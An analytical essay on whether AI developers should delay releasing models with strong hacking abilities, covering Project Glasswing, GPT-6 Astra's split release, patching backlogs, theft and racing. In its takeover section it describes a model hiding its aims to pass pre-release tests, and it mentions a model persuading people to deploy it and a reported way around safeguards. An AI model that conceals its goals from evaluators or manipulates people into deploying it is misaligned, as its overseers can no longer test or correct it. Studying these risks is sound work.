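If other developers will eventually train an equally capable model, a developer that withholds its own can only gain time. Many defenders of the policy accept this and argue that society can use the time to prepare, after which it matters much less who has the model. For example, someone who steals a model that is good at breaking into computers will get little from it if people have already fixed the flaws it would exploit.

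This is the strongest defence of withholding a model, but it works only if people finish preparing before others have the capability.

### What has to happen during the delay

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. For each flaw, defenders have to find it, check that it is real, write a repair and install it. If *D* is the time between defenders getting the model and attackers getting an equivalent, the delay protects people from that flaw only if:

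*t*(find) + *t*(check) + *t*(repair) + *t*(install) < *D*

So far AI has mainly shortened the first of these. Installation matters as much as the others, because attackers can study a published repair to work out what was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. Once attackers have such a model, publishing a repair may put anyone slow to install it in more danger than before.

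The time *D* starts when defenders get access, not when the developer finishes training. If only the developer's staff can use the model, rivals are catching up while most defenders haven't started. The staff can search other people's software for flaws, but they can't install fixes on other people's machines. The argument for a temporary delay therefore supports limited release much better than purely internal use.

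### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an online essay. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give the model to selected defenders. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

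Anthropic gave two reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. The first was that defenders needed a head start, because AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and other developers would soon have the same ability. The second was that Anthropic lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It never planned to release Mythos Preview to the general public, but hoped to release other models of that class once it had such safeguards. It also warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

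Anthropic reported on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total.

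More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone may read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
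| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

The number reported includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent without an outside review. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the total, or roughly three a day since the project began. At that rate they would need about four years to repair the other 4,458. This estimate is crude because many of the reports are recent, some will prove mistaken, and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. The dashboard also doesn't show how many users have installed the repairs.

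Repairing flaws is now evidently slower than finding them. In May Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So some of the most effective defensive work didn't need the restricted model.

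Critics think the project has achieved much less than Anthropic suggests. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger count is a different measure from the dashboard's 629, but it rose by only 15 between early September and early November, while Anthropic marked 1,668 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. The others may be of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them first.

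Some reports also waste the maintainers' time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 45 reports that Anthropic sent to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. Of the 34 that Stenberg had examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for others to check its figures, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If it was no better, withholding it did little to protect people, because attackers could already use an equally good model. However, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed an unusually large jump in hacking ability, which suggests that Mythos was better.

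### Why Anthropic ended the delay

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic executive who attributed the timing to greater confidence in the company's safeguards. Fable 5 passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these restrictions lifted.

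So Anthropic ended the delay when it had better filters, though most of the repairs were unfinished. By late May, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The release could still be reasonable if the filters stop ordinary criminals from using the model for attacks. But the filters run on Anthropic's servers, so they don't restrict a thief who has the weights or a rival with a similar model.

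The American government soon doubted the filters too, and on 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that Anthropic understood the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that general access to Fable 5 returned at the end of the month.

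The size of the head start Glasswing gave defenders depends on who counts as a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which made a comparable jump in hacking, the same month Glasswing began. Outsiders also got into Mythos Preview itself through contractors' access. But in mid-October the best open-weight model still seemed to be behind Mythos Preview at hacking, so defenders had at least six months before anyone could download an equivalent. Well-staffed companies could repair a great deal in that time, but volunteers needed much longer to clear their backlog.

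In October and November, the rush to repair software flaws caused disruptions of its own. According to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, some operators took government sites offline after weaknesses were found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, because they feared they couldn't install repairs in time. The experts Reuters interviewed agreed that defenders now have less time, but disagreed about whether successful attacks would increase. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes several American outages in November, only one of which officials had publicly tied to AI. In that outage, an internal communications system at the National Security Agency failed while the agency was repairing a flaw that people had found with heavy help from AI.

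### The split release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted part of what GPT-6 Astra could do instead of withholding the whole model. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or if it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

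In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level. It planned to release the model soon, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI said it would later extend these to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

A split release lets most customers use the model for ordinary work while defenders get its dangerous capabilities first. It also lets the developer earn money from the whole model. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep enlarging the group with full access.

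The size of that group is hard to choose, because a group large enough to prepare most of society would probably let in at least one attacker. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the strongest tools. If each approved organisation had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an outsider in (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Such a failure is less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cut off an intruder who only has a login.

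### Why a delay can leave people less prepared

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that developers and governments underestimate the downsides of waiting. Developers keep improving their internal models while the public uses older ones. If a company then releases a much stronger model, people have to adapt to several steps of progress at once.

The writer is mostly worried about a takeover, either by a misaligned AI or by a few people who control an obedient one:

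1. A company uses an internal model to do AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor.
2. The successor's goals depend on the goals of the model that helped to build it.
3. If those goals are bad, testing the successor before public release comes too late. It may be able to pass the tests while hiding its aims, and the company will be under strong pressure to release something so useful.

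On this view, the dangerous moment is when a company lets a model automate its research, and delaying public release does nothing about that. The delay may make matters worse, because outsiders who see only weaker models have less reason to demand action. Public release also spreads power more widely, gives outside safety researchers better models to study, and shows people what AI can do. The writer thinks giving a model only to selected partners provides few of these benefits.

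*Beware delaying public deployment* therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. If a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the writer would even prefer the company to release it publicly before using it for that research. The writer would probably have released Mythos soon after training, because they thought its risk of causing a global catastrophe was low.

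The writer concedes that the biggest drawback of releasing a model may be that it helps competitors do AI research, both directly and through distillation, which brings dangerous AI sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage. Filters against these uses might help. The writer expects a delay in release to reduce misuse in the short term. The effect is less clear over one to five years, because defenders learn from each release, and after five years the delay probably does harm.

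A developer could always keep the public version one step behind, so that defenders had the better model. That might work, but the developer would have to give up a great deal of revenue and keep resisting the temptation to release something newer. A sudden jump in capability, by the developer or a rival, could then catch people unprepared.

The writer calls these conclusions tentative, and they depend heavily on whether takeover is the main danger. Someone mainly worried about hackers in the next six months has good reason to prefer the delay. Glasswing supports part of each view. Its partners fixed flaws before most attackers could have had access to the model, but the thousands of organisations outside the project had to use weaker tools.

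### Cyber attacks and biological attacks

*Beware delaying public deployment* says that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders with biological weapons than with hacking. But it also says that a developer can more easily train a model to refuse dangerous requests in biology than in hacking without getting in defenders' way.

In hacking, defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing: a flaw in a program and proof that it works. A filter that stops one also stops the other, so a company that wants to help defenders has to decide whom to trust. By contrast, few people who prepare for epidemics need instructions for making a virus more dangerous, so a company can refuse such requests from nearly everyone and still release the model for other uses.

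A delay also achieves less in biology. Months of early access to Mythos Preview let Mozilla repair hundreds of software flaws, and users could then download the fixes, but there is no comparable update for people's bodies. Governments could use the time to stockpile protective equipment, improve the air in buildings and control who can order DNA, but these projects take years and are needed even without a new model. A developer that withholds a model because of biological risk should therefore say what it expects to change during the delay. Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model may help more than waiting, since that also limits what a thief gets.

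### A lead as time for safety work

Developers may also want time to make the next models safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly. He argues that if the leading country is one or two years ahead at that point, its developers can slow down to make their systems safe, but with a lead of only one or two months they would have to race through the most dangerous period.

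Theft could remove such a lead overnight. A rival that stole a model capable of AI research could start automating its own research, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner thought that in 2024, protecting training methods was arguably even more important than protecting weights. A rival would gain little from stealing the models of that time, but companies were already working out the methods for much more powerful ones. He estimates that better methods improve efficiency by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, so two years of secret methods would be worth ten times as much computing, and four years a hundred times.

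He thinks companies can keep these secrets if they try. Some trading firms keep theirs, even though an employee could tell a rival the essentials in an hour. He accepts that security slows research, and says no company will accept this slowdown alone while its rivals don't. But he thinks a country is better off making slightly slower progress and keeping it than having a rival steal everything. He thinks companies would need something close to a government project to stop a leading state that makes theft its top priority.

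Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, and predicted that without better security, key methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail closed models by months. Leaked secrets could explain this small gap, but so could independent research and distillation.

A lead is also useful for safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The leader could instead use the time to get further ahead, especially if it fears another rival. To outsiders, a secure two-year lead looks much like the gap between internal and public models that *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against.

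There is also an argument that better security could encourage racing. Suppose two states compete to build the most capable AI. Let *W* be the value of being the only one with it, *L* the value of being the one without it, and *S* the value to each if both have it. If the loser has a chance *q* of stealing the model, then:

- the winner expects (1 − *q*)*W* + *qS*
- the loser expects (1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*
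- the gain from winning is the difference, (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*).

If better security cuts the chance of theft from 90% to 10%, the advantage of winning the race over losing it becomes nine times as large. Each state then has more reason to hurry, and the one that falls behind has more reason to sabotage the other.

This effect is possible, but nobody has shown that it is large. It would matter little if states already race about as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo expects. Good security also lets a leader slow down without worrying that a thief will steal its model and overtake it. Security would help most alongside an agreement that gave both sides a reason not to race.

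### What could last longer than a secret

Several measures might go on protecting people after a capability has spread, or stop it from spreading in the first place:

| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on computing hardware | Rivals training an equivalent, and thieves using a stolen model on a large scale | Small-scale use of stolen weights, and anything the developer does itself |
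| Agreements between states | Racing and independent rediscovery | Cheating, and misuse by the governments that enforce them |
| Broad defensive preparation | Attacks by anyone, however they got a model | Attacks without a good defence |
| Deleting the weights | Later theft, misuse or harmful action involving that model | Copies already taken, and training another model |
| Not training the model | Every danger from that developer's own model | Other developers |

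Training a model to refuse thieves isn't in the table, because a thief could probably retrain it to have different values.

Hardware controls work best before anyone steals the model, because training takes far more chips than running the finished model. Aschenbrenner guessed that American limits on chip exports roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold each year, a follower offsets that higher cost in about a year, unless the controls become stricter.

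An agreement between states could last longer because it can cover training as well as equipment. But it would have to include internal models. If it covered only public release, every party could keep building stronger models in secret, and the gap between secret and public models would grow. Falling training costs would also make cheating steadily harder to detect.

Defensive preparation is the only measure in the table that doesn't depend on keeping a model or its ingredients away from anybody. The most durable kind protects systems without repairing flaws one at a time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that need more than a password, and detailed records of activity, all of which help even when a repair arrives late. It also suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent certain common errors. Governments aren't necessarily investing in this work.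 Mother Jones reports that the main American cybersecurity agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and that the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million.

Deleting the weights costs little, but the developer loses the model it paid to train, including any use of it for defence. Deletion makes most sense for a research model that nobody intends to sell or needs for further study. The developer would have to find and delete every backup, and its staff would still know how to train another model.

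Not training the model would also prevent harm during training and testing, which deleting it afterwards cannot do. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a model too dangerous to use either publicly or internally may be too dangerous to train, because somebody could steal it or the model could persuade people to deploy it. But this is difficult to know in advance. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which most AI companies are trying to improve. To be sure of avoiding dangerous hacking ability, a developer might have to give up better programming ability as well, and its competitors would be free to continue developing both.
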